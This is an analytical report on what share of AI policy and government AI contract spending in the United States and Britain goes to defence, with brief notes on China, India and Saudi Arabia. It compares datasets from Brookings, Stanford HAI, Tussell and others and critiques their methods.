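The critics are right that both institutes narrowed their remits, but the case that this was a move towards defence is weaker, at least in Britain. Both stayed in civilian departments, so their budgets still count as civilian, and both had already tested for cyber and biological risks under their old names. Fraud and child abuse are matters for the police rather than for defence.

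The June 2026 order is better evidence for the United States, because it gives the NSA the power to designate frontier models. The Commerce Department, which runs the renamed centre, has only a consulting role, which according to BGR the White House added between the May draft and the final text. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, takes a similar view of the order as a whole. The NSA's budget is secret, so spending on these tests will be harder to trace than if a civilian institute had kept the job.

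### China, India and Saudi Arabia

China's 2017 plan is the clearest example of a single document covering both civilian and military AI. One of its six main tasks was military-civil fusion, in which civilian companies and universities share technology, people and facilities with the armed forces and arms industry. The sharing is meant to go both ways. The State Council, China's cabinet, wanted AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) attributes the same approach to Russia.

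More recent Chinese AI documents mention defence less. "AI Plus", the State Council's August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, but has no military heading. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan, adopted two months later, discuss AI in two places. The economic chapters promote AI Plus, and the section on the armed forces calls for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and of ways to counter them. In such texts, the party has largely replaced the phrase "military-civil fusion" with "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities". The two phrases have much the same meaning, so the change probably does not reflect a retreat from the policy.

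India planned civilian and defence AI separately in 2018. NITI Aayog, a government think tank, chose healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport as the priorities of its National Strategy for AI. A defence ministry task force under Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata group, made its own recommendations that summer. In 2019 the ministry set up a Defence AI Council under the defence minister, and an agency to run projects. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024 and which pays for the GPUs mentioned earlier, is also a civilian programme.

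Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy gives priority to education, government, healthcare, energy and transport. The kingdom's military ambitions are in Vision 2030, its general economic plan, which aims to spend half of the military equipment budget at home. AI for the Saudi forces would come under that target whether or not the AI strategy mentioned it. The Indian and Saudi strategies lack defence content mostly because of which ministry wrote them.

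### Measuring the defence content of strategies

Researchers have done little systematic work on how much of these strategies concerns defence. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) comes closest. It analyses leading nations' AI strategies with Leximancer, a program that groups words that often occur together into concepts, and concepts into themes. Defence was not among the four top themes, which were AI, technology, data and government. Where AI and government overlapped, the concepts included research, funding, business and work.

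This result is useful for describing what the strategies are mainly about, but it is weak evidence of military intentions. A program that looks for the most common themes will tend to miss a two-page section on the armed forces, even if that section contains the document's firmest commitments. A sample of national AI strategies also excludes separate defence strategies, so the result for Britain or India depends on which documents are chosen. A better test would include both kinds of document, count commitments rather than words, and have human readers check how the software sorts the text, though it would still miss classified annexes.

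### From the text to the money

Denford and colleagues tried to check a strategy directly against spending by comparing American AI contracts with the three pillars of the Action Plan. They found strong support for the innovation pillar in the growth and variety of contracts. For the infrastructure pillar, they could not work out how much federal money goes into data centres. They saw little sign of the international pillar, since most of the money goes to the Pentagon, which is unlikely to share the results abroad.

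The first finding needs some caution. The latest batch of contracts runs from September 2023 to March 2026, and about 22 of those 30 months came before the White House published the plan in July 2025. The growth may reflect a trend that began under Biden and that the plan endorsed. Contracts are also an odd measure of a pillar that is largely about removing regulation, because deregulation would mostly affect companies that sell nothing to the government.

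The American defence texts contain little information about spending. In the January strategy, the Department of War names its sources of money (existing programmes, the 2025 reconciliation law and a reserve held back from other budgets) but gives no amounts for the seven projects. NSPM-11 makes its plan for secure computing centres "subject to the availability of appropriations". The June executive order's only instruction about grants is to find out whether existing programmes have money to spare for work on detecting software vulnerabilities.

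A strategy can still redirect money that a department already has. Hegseth told the Pentagon's cost assessment office to review the funding of any exercise or experiment that makes no meaningful use of AI. Commanders who want to keep their budgets therefore have a reason to add AI, or at least to relabel existing work as AI. Both would raise a count of AI spending based on labels, but only adding AI would change what the forces do.

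Private investment complicates the comparison further. The Department of War plans to use partnerships with companies to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars they are investing in AI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, interprets the strategy as a deliberate merging of military, economic and diplomatic aims. If the companies pay for the data centres and the Pentagon only rents time on them, government records will show the rent but not the construction cost.

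Britain's defence review recommended that the MoD spend at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technologies each year, and the government kept a 10% target in its Defence Investment Plan of June 2026. This is the clearest case in either country of a spending plan adopting a figure from a strategy. But "novel technologies" covers much besides AI, so the MoD could meet the target while buying very little AI. Andrew Dorman, a professor of international security at King's College London, doubted whether the review's recommendations had enough funding. The House of Lords Library quotes his complaint that the reviewers had fallen back on the "standard defence-review tactic of assuming efficiency savings".

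## Defence in American AI contracts and grants

The armed forces account for about 99%, 74% or 12% of American government AI spending, depending on which records an analyst adds up. These figures come from two datasets. Denford and colleagues, in their latest review for the Brookings Institution, add up the ceilings of contracts whose descriptions mention AI. Stanford HAI adds up obligations, and includes grants, other transaction agreements and ordinary contracts.

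| What the analysts add up | Period | Defence | All departments | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract ceilings (Denford and colleagues) | Sept 2023 – Mar 2026 | $90.7bn | $91.8bn | 98.9% |
| Obligations, contracts and other transaction agreements (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | $600m | $810m | 74.1% |
| Obligations, grants (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | $112m | $5.05bn | 2.2% |
| Obligations, all three combined | 2024 | $712m | $5.86bn | 12% |

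The 12% is calculated from the two rows above it, as Stanford HAI does not publish that figure. Defence accounted for 74.1% of $810 million (about $600 million) and 2.2% of $5.05 billion (about $112 million), for a total of about $712 million out of $5.86 billion.

### How grants lower the defence share

Grants make up 86% of the 2024 total, and civilian departments award nearly all of them. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, awarded 41.6% of AI grant money that year, and the National Science Foundation 37.6%. The Pentagon awarded less than the Department of Agriculture. Stanford HAI counts 22,364 AI grants since 2013, compared with 3,347 contracts and 185 other transaction agreements.

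The armed forces' share of contracts has barely changed on this measure. From 2013 to 2024, they had 73% of the $4.6 billion that agencies obligated under contracts and other transaction agreements, almost the same as in 2024. Their share of all AI money has fallen because grants have grown much faster. Calculated from Stanford HAI's running totals, contract obligations stayed between about $580 million and $700 million a year from 2021 to 2024, while grants tripled from about $1.7 billion to just over $5 billion. Counting only its contracts, defence had at least 16% of the $20.4 billion total for 2013–24, but in 2024 it had 12%.

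The grant figures may include a good deal of research that only uses AI, such as a biology project that analyses its data with machine learning. That would make the defence share look too low, though not by enough to change the picture. If half of the grant money had nothing to do with AI, the 2024 share would be about 20%. The armed forces also pay for much of their research through contracts and their own laboratories, so grants are a poor guide to how much military AI research there is. (The Pentagon's budget requests, which cover some of that work, are a separate measure.)

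A more serious limitation is that the Stanford figures stop at the end of 2024. They miss America's AI Action Plan, the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy and the largest AI contracts the armed forces have signed.

### The Brookings reviews

The Brookings data run to March 2026. Denford and his co-authors have run their keyword search three times on contract data from the company Leadership Connect. The second review was *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024).

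| Review | Contracts signed | Defence ceilings | Civilian ceilings | Defence share of ceilings | Obligations, all departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Oct 2016 – Jan 2022 | $269m | $86m | 76% | $261m |
| 2024 | Jan 2022 – Sept 2023 | $4.3bn | $238m | 95% | $675m |
| 2026 | Sept 2023 – Mar 2026 | $90.7bn | $1.1bn | 98.9% | $7.2bn |

The civilian column is the total minus the defence figure. Civilian ceilings rose about thirteenfold between the first and last reviews, and the civilian share fell sharply only because defence ceilings rose more than three hundredfold. Larson and colleagues wrote that defence had grown so much that other agencies had become "a rounding error", which describes the percentages fairly but could give the impression that civilian AI contracting had stalled.

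Agencies had obligated 74% of the potential value of their AI contracts in the first review, 15% in the second and 8% in the third. Potential value was therefore fairly close to committed money in 2022, but is now mostly a ceiling on future orders. Denford and colleagues find that contracts priced separately for each order account for most of the potential value, and describe this as a sign that agencies want room to experiment.

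Denford and colleagues do not give a defence share of the $7.2 billion in obligations, but their figures set a minimum. A contract should not have more money obligated than its ceiling allows, so civilian departments can have obligated at most $1.1 billion. That leaves at least $6.1 billion for defence, or 85%. (The same reasoning gives minimums of 67% for the first review and 65% for the second, which are too loose to show whether the share of obligations rose.)

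Ceilings explain only part of the gap between 99% and 74%, because even on obligations, defence has a larger share in the Brookings data than in Stanford HAI's. One likely reason is that most of the Brookings period falls after 2024. Another is that Stanford HAI guards against overcounting large contracts in which AI plays a small part, and the keyword search does not.

Neither the 85% nor the 99% includes grants. If AI grants stayed at their 2024 level through the 30 months that the latest review covers, with the same 2.2% going to defence, adding them to the $7.2 billion would lower the defence share to about a third. This estimate mixes two definitions, and grants may well have fallen since 2024, so it shows only that including grants would still change the defence share a great deal.

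### Problems with the Brookings figures

The three reviews cover periods of about 63, 20 and 30 months. Divided by the number of months, defence ceilings rose from $4 million a month to $216 million and then to $3 billion, while civilian ceilings rose from $1.4 million to $12 million and then to $37 million. Defence still grew much faster. The dates are uncertain, though. Denford and colleagues say the second batch runs from January 2022 to September 2023, while Larson and colleagues described it as the single year to August 2023.

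The second and third reviews also seem to count different things. Larson and colleagues reported that the Pentagon's contracts rose from 254 to 657, but they found only 489 new contracts across the whole government, so the 657 must be a running total that includes the earlier 254. The 2026 figures cannot be running totals, because NASA's count falls from 115 contracts to 71. If the dollar figures follow the same pattern, the small drop in NASA's contracts from $47 million to $45 million is probably an artefact. NASA would have signed about $8 million of new AI contracts in the second period and $45 million in the third, an increase. The correction would raise the defence share for 2024 only from 95% to 96%.

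Denford and colleagues wrongly report that defence grew by 1,605% between 2024 and 2026. A rise from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion is about 2,000%. The published figure also conflicts with their own total, which grew by 1,912%, because defence's share could not have increased unless it grew faster than the total. The $4.3 billion for 2024 is about 1,607% of the $269 million for 2022, so the 1,605% figure may be left over from that earlier comparison. The same researchers, Dawson, Denford and Desouza, repeat it in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, an article for IBM. The 2026 review also reprints the 2024 dollar figures for each industry code, so readers cannot check its claim that two codes cover 98% of spending.

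The 76% starting figure is uncertain too. It does not appear in the first review, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, which put defence at 87% of contract value within professional, scientific and technical services, the category that held over 95% of the spending. That review also listed 663 contracts, 504 of them with a dollar value, and more than $1 billion in spending in that category. The later reviews give 472 contracts and $355 million for the same batch, and do not explain the change. If 87% is closer to the truth, the defence share rose from 87% to 99%, about half the increase that the later reviews imply.

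Company names may also have distorted the early data. In the first review, the only vendor with more than ten contracts was AI Solutions, which had 56 with NASA and 10 with the Pentagon. The next two were AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. The search very likely picked up some contracts because of the supplier's name. Since NASA is a civilian agency, the AI Solutions contracts would have made the defence share in 2022 look lower than it was, and the later rise steeper.

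Most of the increase in potential value between the first two reviews comes from 251 new awards that had no money obligated. Larson and colleagues found 226 with a ceiling of $15 million and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million, which add up to $4.1 billion, or 91% of all the potential value in the 2024 review. Without them the total would be about $420 million, not far above the $355 million of the first review. They suspect that officials had set the awards at the highest value they had authority to sign, to be filled in later. The Pentagon does sign umbrella deals with many suppliers at once. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, mentions one for AI testing with 79 companies.

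CSET's own experiment with contract records shows why keyword searches can be unreliable. Its researchers searched for three software technologies by strict text matching and found only 15 to 20 contracts for each. They called the results preliminary because technologies cut across industry codes, agencies report contracts differently, and terms change as a field develops. The terms for AI are now changing. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has renamed its AI buying page *Buy SI*, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". If that wording spreads to contract descriptions, searches for "AI" will start to miss contracts, more of them civilian than defence if the Pentagon keeps the old term.

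These errors do not change the main finding that defence held by far the largest part of AI contract ceilings in all three reviews. The gap in 2026 is much too large for them to explain. However, they make the growth rates too unreliable to use.

### The largest Pentagon AI contracts

Two Army agreements dominate the recent record. In July 2025 the Army signed an agreement with the data-analysis company Palantir, with a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years. U.S. Army (2025) says the agreement is meant to replace 75 contracts with one and obtain volume discounts, and that the ceiling does not represent "any specific obligations or commitments". In March 2026 the Army signed a similar contract with Anduril, which makes drones and military software. It has a ceiling of $20 billion, runs for five years with an option for five more, and replaces more than 120 separate purchases, according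 to U.S. Army (2026). Mathews (2026), writing in *Fortune*, sees the Anduril deal as part of a move from small trials with defence start-ups to large bets on a few of them.

A search for "AI" in contract notices would add the Anduril contract's $20 billion to the AI total, but the same search of Army announcements would not find the deal. The notice, which DefenseScoop (2026) quotes, covers the company's "AI-enabled Lattice suite" along with hardware, data, computing infrastructure and technical support. The Army's announcement does not mention AI and calls the purchase "IT commercial solutions". Some of the money may also not be military, because the Army says other parts of the government can benefit from the contract, and a civilian agency might pay for its own orders.

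Denford and colleagues' data end in March 2026, so they may not include the Anduril contract. Dawson and colleagues list Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as firms that dominate the total value, but not Anduril. The ceiling of Anduril's contract alone would be more than a fifth of the total, so Anduril's omission suggests that the contract came too late to be counted. If the data include both Army deals, the deals make up about a third of the $91.8 billion.

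Removing them would barely change the defence share, however. Without those $30 billion, defence would still have $60.7 billion out of $61.8 billion, or 98%. The share is so high because civilian ceilings are tiny, not because of any single defence contract.

Counting one civilian agreement would change the defence share far more. *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025* (Host, 2025) ranks a $20 billion Treasury agreement for cybersecurity services first. Treasury is a civilian department, so this is not a defence contract. Host's description of the services does not mention AI, although one of the ten suppliers advertises "AI-enabled" cybersecurity. Still, counting the agreement as AI would be no less reasonable than counting all of Anduril's hardware. If Denford and colleagues had included it, the defence share would have been 81% instead of 99%.

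The other entries on Host's list are just as loosely connected to AI. They include a $1.6 billion order for Booz Allen to analyse intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, and a $1.3 billion contract to run computer networks for the Army in Europe and Africa. These probably involve some AI, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

Analysts also risk counting the same purchases twice. When the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one, the old contracts remained in the historical records. Any that mentioned AI could appear in an analyst's total alongside the ceiling of the contract that replaced them.

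The Pentagon has continued to award large contracts since the Brookings data end. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reports that a memo told agencies to find uses for the company's software but did not address the justification that the rules require for buying without competition. In October the Army awarded Anduril up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend a command-and-control system to more units, starting with I Corps, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). If these awards are orders under the existing Army agreements, the ceilings already include them, and adding them to a running total would count them twice.

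Spread evenly over ten years, the Palantir ceiling would be $1 billion a year, more than all the AI contracts and other transaction agreements that Stanford HAI counted across the government in 2024. The Army may never order that much, but if it orders even half, the defence share of obligations in 2026 or 2027 could be much higher than 74%.

### How defence compares with its share of all contracts

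The armed forces' 74% share of AI contracts in Stanford HAI's data is about ten percentage points higher than their share of federal contracts in general. According to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026), the Pentagon obligated $521 billion of the $808 billion in unclassified federal contracts in fiscal 2025, or 64.5%. Agencies therefore obligated about $2.90 in defence contracts for each civilian dollar of AI, compared with about $1.80 across all purchases.

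The baseline may be slightly too low because of a recording error. In September 2025 the State Department entered the ceilings of eight maintenance awards as obligations, which added nearly $22.7 billion to the year's total. Deltek's *Defense and Aerospace Contracting is Poised for Future Growth* reports that the department reversed all but $70,800 of it that December, after the fiscal year had ended. If Bloomberg Government's total still contains the error, the true defence share of all contracts was about 66%. Counts of obligations can therefore include ceilings by accident, although an error that large is probably rare.

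Other analysts who count obligations get similar shares. Deltek, which sells market research to government contractors, found $5.6 billion in AI contract obligations over fiscal years 2022 to 2024, 72% of it from defence (*Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, 2025). That total is nearly three times what Stanford HAI found under contracts for roughly the same years, so the two must define AI very differently, but their defence shares are only two percentage points apart. An older analysis, Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Guidance*, put defence at 64% of unclassified AI contract dollars since fiscal 2018, almost exactly its share of all contracts.

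| Obligations under contracts | Period | Defence share |
|---|---|---|
| AI contracts (Bloomberg Government) | From fiscal 2018, in data to fiscal 2022 | 64% |
| AI contracts (Deltek) | Fiscal 2022–24 | 72% |
| AI contracts and other transaction agreements (Stanford HAI) | 2013–24 | 73% |
| AI contracts and other transaction agreements (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 74% |
| All contracts (Bloomberg Government) | Fiscal 2025 | 64.5% |

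The first three rows are based on different definitions of AI, so they should not be read as a rising trend. In Deltek's data, defence obligations grew by 1% over the three years and civilian obligations by 20%, so the defence share fell slightly. The Treasury's AI obligations nearly tripled, and those of the Department of Homeland Security more than doubled.

The baseline can fairly be compared with the 74%, since both use obligations, but not with the 99%, which uses contract ceilings. The Pentagon probably accounts for a high share of contract ceilings for all sorts of goods, because it signs so many long umbrella agreements. Until someone calculates that share, it is hard to say how unusual the 99% for AI is.

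### Civilian AI that costs almost nothing

Spending records have been a particularly bad guide to civilian use of AI since the summer of 2025, when companies began to offer the government their chatbots almost free. In August, GSA (2025) announced the first deal, which gave each agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Two weeks later, GSA (2025) announced that Google would charge $0.47 per agency for its Gemini models. These deals are part of OneGov, a programme through which GSA negotiates prices for the whole government.

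FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* cites a GSA official as saying that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under OneGov, making it available to about 3.4 million people. At $1 or less per agency, 120 orders would cost about $120. Total spending on civilian AI contracts therefore barely reflects the arrival of chatbots in most of the government.

GSA puts the savings from these AI deals at about $1.4 billion, more than the $1.1 billion total of civilian ceilings in the latest Brookings data. That is a generous estimate of what the software is worth, since it presumably starts from prices that agencies might never have agreed to pay, and GSA has an incentive to report large savings. The 3.4 million people probably include many Pentagon staff, so the deals hide some defence use too. Still, if civilian departments had paid close to normal prices, their share of AI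 spending would look much larger.

The same effect will soon work in reverse. The original OpenAI deal has ended, and GSA has replaced it with a 27-month agreement that took effect on 1 October 2026 and gives agencies a 50% discount on usage. Anthropic, despite its dispute with the Pentagon, now offers civilian and other agencies a 40% discount on usage until January 2029. Google, xAI and Perplexity still charge less than 50 cents per agency, but those offers expire in February and March 2027. Civilian AI spending will therefore probably rise sharply in the 2027 records even if usage does not change, and the measured defence share could fall for that reason alone.

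How sharply costs rise depends on how well agencies can bargain. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, argues that the period of low prices gave staff time to build their work around one product, so agencies are now less able to walk away. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected companies to base the new prices on actual usage. FedScoop reports both views, which suggest that agencies will pay more.

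*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, gives other reasons to distrust spending as a measure of AI use. The auditors examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon, and 44 related contracts and agreements. The sample is small and was chosen for variety, so it does not represent the whole government, but it shows how AI gets into agencies.

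Agencies acquire some AI without asking for it. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that the agency had never listed as a requirement. The Department of Veterans Affairs obtained medical software with AI functions through an order on an existing GSA contract. The descriptions of these purchases would not necessarily mention AI.

Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to figures from the federal chief information officer cited by GAO. Federal AI contract obligations, as counted by Stanford HAI, grew by only about 8% that year. Some of the doubling may come from more thorough reporting, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much new AI costs little or comes with purchases that aren't labelled as AI.

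Defence AI spending can also be hidden in larger purchases, where the sums may be much bigger. Officials responsible for the XM-30, a planned Army combat vehicle, told GAO about a proposal to license targeting software at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licensing it for the whole fleet would have cost over $500 million a year, more than 60% of what Stanford HAI counted for all agencies' AI contracts in 2024. The Army rejected the offer, but if it had accepted, the cost could have been included in the vehicle's budget.

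All five agencies that GAO interviewed about costs said AI prices were hard to understand. Army officials added that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing needed to run it. A contract's value at signing may therefore be a poor forecast of its eventual cost, in civilian departments as much as in the armed forces.

Other records cannot fill the gap because civilian agencies and the Pentagon follow different disclosure rules. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon need not. GAO's auditors had to choose their defence examples from a classified list of more than 200 activities. The Pentagon also makes more use of other transaction agreements, which GAO has warned can be less transparent than ordinary contracts. In 2025 it signed four with leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The public can therefore see large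 defence contract ceilings but no list of defence AI uses, and does not know what most of the listed civilian uses cost.

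## Defence in British AI contracts

The MoD accounts for about 12% of the value of published British AI contracts, compared with 74% or 99% for the Pentagon in American contract studies. The British figure comes from Tussell, a company that sells government contract data to suppliers. Its *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) counts 2,224 AI contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and 12 October 2026, including £604 million awarded by the MoD.

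The largest buyer is the Met Office, the national weather service, because of a single contract. In 2021 it agreed to pay Microsoft £1.03 billion over ten years for a supercomputer. Without that contract, the MoD would be the largest buyer, with about 14% of the total.

UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, reported an earlier Tussell count that ended in November 2024.

| Tussell count | MoD | Whole public sector | MoD share | Share without the supercomputer |
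|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2018 – Nov 2024 | £195m | £2.4bn | 8% | 14% |
| Jan 2018 – Oct 2026 | £604m | £5.2bn | 12% | 14% |

The rise in the MoD's share from 8% to 12% is misleading because the same supercomputer contract made up 43% of the earlier total and only 20% of the later one. Without it, the MoD's contracts and other buyers' contracts both roughly tripled in value.

Differences in scope explain part of the gap between Britain and the United States. The American studies cover only federal agencies, while Tussell covers the whole public sector, including Blackpool Council (£300 million), Transport for London (£259 million) and the universities of Bristol and York. Six of Tussell's ten largest buyers are national bodies, and the MoD accounts for 19% of the value those six awarded, or 29% without the supercomputer. Including smaller departments would lower both figures, so the MoD's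 share is well below the Pentagon's even when only national bodies are counted.

The MoD's share of AI contracts is close to its share of all public procurement. It paid £40.6 billion to outside organisations in 2024/25, according to its *MOD trade, industry and contracts* (2025). Ministers usually put all British public procurement at around £400 billion a year, which would make the MoD's share about 10%. The comparison is rough because it sets one year's payments against nearly nine years of contract values, and the gap between 10% and the MoD's 12% or 14% share of AI contracts is too small to mean much.

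### How Tussell finds AI contracts

Like Denford and colleagues, Tussell searches contract titles and descriptions for keywords, but its keywords also include the names of products and companies. Piggott calls this definition "prudently narrow" and accepts that deciding what counts as AI is highly subjective. Even so, Tussell appears to count the full value of any contract that matches. It ranks Hochtief, a German construction company, as the fourth-largest AI supplier, with £300 million. Blackpool Council's total is also £300 million, so both figures probably come from a single contract, which is more likely to be for a building than for software.

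Tussell's results have changed over time, and its method may have too. The earlier count gave Transport for London £518 million, exactly twice the current figure, so Tussell may have removed a duplicate. *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (Horton, 2025) gives that total to the end of July 2025, but the tracker showed £3.3 billion when Sky News used it that November. Small changes between editions may therefore come from corrections.

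Tussell counts the full value of a contract in the year it is awarded, so its yearly figures are a poor guide to how much the government paid in any year. Its total was £75 million in 2020, £1.15 billion in 2021 and £124 million in 2022. The supercomputer that Microsoft is providing over a decade accounts for nearly all of the 2021 increase.

Even with the supercomputer included, AI is a small part of public-sector spending on computing. Horton cites Tussell's estimate that the £3.45 billion was about 2.5% of the value of all IT services and software contracts. The IT total ends seven months before the AI total, at the end of 2024. Using the £2.4 billion of AI contracts up to November 2024 instead lowers the share to about 1.8%.

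### The MoD's agreements with Palantir

The British defence share depends more on whether Palantir's software counts as AI than on any other classification decision. The MoD has published two three-year enterprise agreements with the company. Tussell's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* records the earlier one, worth up to £75.2 million, for a "software tool-set" at all security classifications. The MoD signed its successor on 30 December 2025, for £240.6 million from April 2026 to March 2029. That is about £80 million a year, up from £25 million.

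The MoD did not describe either purchase as AI. Its contract notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), records the purchase of licences and support for "data analytics capabilities" that help commanders make strategic, tactical and live operational decisions. The notice's procurement code is for software packages and information systems.

Tussell probably counts the new agreement anyway, because its keywords include company names. Palantir's public-sector total rose from £375 million in the earlier count to £670 million in the latest, an increase large enough to include the agreement. If Tussell counts both agreements, they make up £316 million of the MoD's £604 million. Removing them would cut the MoD's share of all AI contracts from 12% to about 6%.

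A similar purchase from a less famous company might be treated differently. In December 2024 the MoD awarded Kainos, a British software company, a contract worth up to £50 million to develop and support the Defence Data Analytics Platform (Ministry of Defence, 2025). This contract is also for defence data analytics, but a search for Palantir's name would not find it. A consistent definition would probably include both the Kainos and Palantir contracts or neither.

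The MoD awarded the £240.6 million agreement without competition. The Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), a notice published two weeks before the signing, argued that only Palantir could license and fully support the system. It said a new supplier would have to rebuild the underlying architecture and get it approved again at the required security levels, and the MoD would have to retrain staff during live operations. The MoD awarded 49% of its new contracts without competition in 2024/25. Because there was no competition for this agreement, its value partly reflects how hard it would be to change supplier, and is a poor measure of how much more AI the MoD is using.

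The published agreements also fall short of what the MoD has paid. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, used freedom of information requests and spending records to find £196 million of MoD spending with Palantir between April 2021 and 2026, on top of £53 million in the six years before. That makes £249 million, of which the earlier agreement explains at most £75 million. The remaining £174 million is close to a *Financial Times* figure of £186 million spent outside published contracts over a decade, which Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, cites. Adding £186 million to the MoD's AI total would raise its share from 12% to about 15%. (This mixes payments with contract values, and some of the money predates 2018.)

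The text of the new contract might show how much of it concerns AI, but the MoD had not released it by 12 November 2026, according to Amin. The law requires the ministry to publish the contract within 90 days or give a public reason for withholding it. An official told Amin that the delay was an "admin error".

### The minister's answer

In December 2025 an MP asked how many AI contracts the Ministry of Defence (MoD) had awarded since 5 July 2024. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied on 23 January 2026 that it had awarded two, and that "many more contracts, not classified as AI" would contain elements of AI (Ministry of Defence, 2026). On the same day, the MoD published the details of its £240.6 million agreement with Palantir.

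Pollard's count of two contracts and Tussell's total of £604 million can both be right. Pollard counted contracts that the MoD classes as AI, over about 18 months, and gave no values. Tussell adds up the value of every contract since 2018 that matches a keyword, however the MoD classes it. A large data contract with Palantir can therefore add £240.6 million to Tussell's total without appearing in Pollard's count.

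It is harder to tell which two contracts Pollard meant. The most obvious candidate is a £17.5 million purchase that the Ministry of Defence (MoD) announced in *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025), the day after the MP's question. It has "AI" in the title and provides technical support to the Defence AI Centre, including work on generative AI and on testing whether systems are safe to rely on. But it has five lots, each with a different supplier. If each lot counts as a contract, this purchase alone exceeds Pollard's total, so the MoD either counted it once or applied a stricter test.

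CSIS has pointed out that MoD buyers lack a common vocabulary for comparing AI products. Officials counting AI contracts therefore have to decide how much AI a contract must involve to count, and Pollard did not explain where the MoD draws the line. His answer is best read as a count of purchases in which AI is the main item. It does not show that the British forces buy hardly any AI.

### Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence

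Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence is an MoD framework agreement for software that helps soldiers decide what to do about a target. It is the main purchasing route for ASGARD, a British Army programme that aims to speed up battlefield decisions. Published values for the framework differ widely.

| Value | What it measures |
|---|---|
| £900m | Press total for five lots of £180m each |
| £216m | The MoD's estimate, with VAT |
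| £180m | The MoD's ceiling, without VAT |
| £26 | £1 entered for each of 26 suppliers |

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) tender *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025) gives each lot a value of £180 million, but explains that the lots may share it and puts the total at £180 million. Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, reported that the framework was worth up to £900 million, and CSIS later used the same figure, which is five times too high. When it named the winners in January 2026, the Ministry of Defence (2026) confirmed that £180 million was the maximum for the four core years and did not commit it to spending anything. The suppliers include Anduril, Helsing, BT and Oracle, and each has a nominal contract of £1 until the MoD places orders.

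Adding the framework to Tussell's total would give the MoD about 25% of British AI contracts if the framework is valued at £900 million, or about 15% if it is valued at £180 million. The MoD's total rose by £409 million between the two counts, but the framework at £180 million and the new Palantir agreement together come to £421 million, so Tussell probably does not currently include the framework in full.

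The framework's description has changed, as has its value. The tender referred to modern AI and machine learning, but the MoD's description of the award mentions neither. A keyword search of tenders would therefore find the framework, but a search of awards alone could easily miss it. Not all of the framework is for AI. One lot covers developing and running machine-learning models, while the others cover data integration, applications, computing equipment for use in the field, and services such as training.

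An analyst using the broad definition could reasonably count the framework in full, but one using the narrow definition would have to wait for the individual orders and judge each by its contents.

### Defence spending missing from the records

The Palantir payments suggest that public records understate MoD spending, and so does Tussell's other work. Tussell's *Defence Procurement Tracker* (2025), which uses invoices, puts MoD spending with private contractors at £54.7 billion between the start of 2019 and early 2025. The MoD's statistics show £78 billion of payments in 2023/24 and 2024/25 alone. The official figure also includes payments to governments and other public bodies, but that cannot explain most of the gap. The MoD paid BAE Systems alone £6.7 billion in 2024/25, while Tussell's total for all private contractors averages about £9 billion a year.

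The published method for Tussell's analysis of government IT spending, done for the software company SAS, includes a warning about "security and confidentiality restrictions on MOD spend data" (SAS's *'Data Divide' biggest barrier to Government's AI plans says report*). Tussell also found through a freedom of information request that the US government had invoiced the MoD for about £700 million a year since 2022 for things such as the F-35 fighter programme, with no public contract notice.

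These gaps concern invoices and defence purchases in general, whereas the AI tracker relies on contract notices, so they cannot be used to correct the 12%. They do suggest that the true figure is more likely to be above 12% than below it. Civilian records are also incomplete. Amin cites research by Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, which found that three in ten contracts signed under the 2023 procurement law remain unpublished.

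### Stanford's figures for Britain and Europe

Stanford HAI provides a second count of British AI contracts, but no defence share. It estimates that European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts in 2013–24, with Britain accounting for $1.6 billion across 738 contracts. British contracts in 2024 totalled $454 million. The average British contract was worth about $2.2 million but the median was below $500,000, so here too a few large awards account for much of the money.

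Stanford HAI finds much less spending than Tussell, which counts 1,150 contracts worth £2.4 billion over a shorter period, 2018–24. One reason is that Stanford HAI must have left out all or part of the Met Office supercomputer contract, because its total for all of Europe rose by only about $730 million in 2021, well below that contract's value. It also leaves out Northern Ireland, where it had no automatic way to collect the data.

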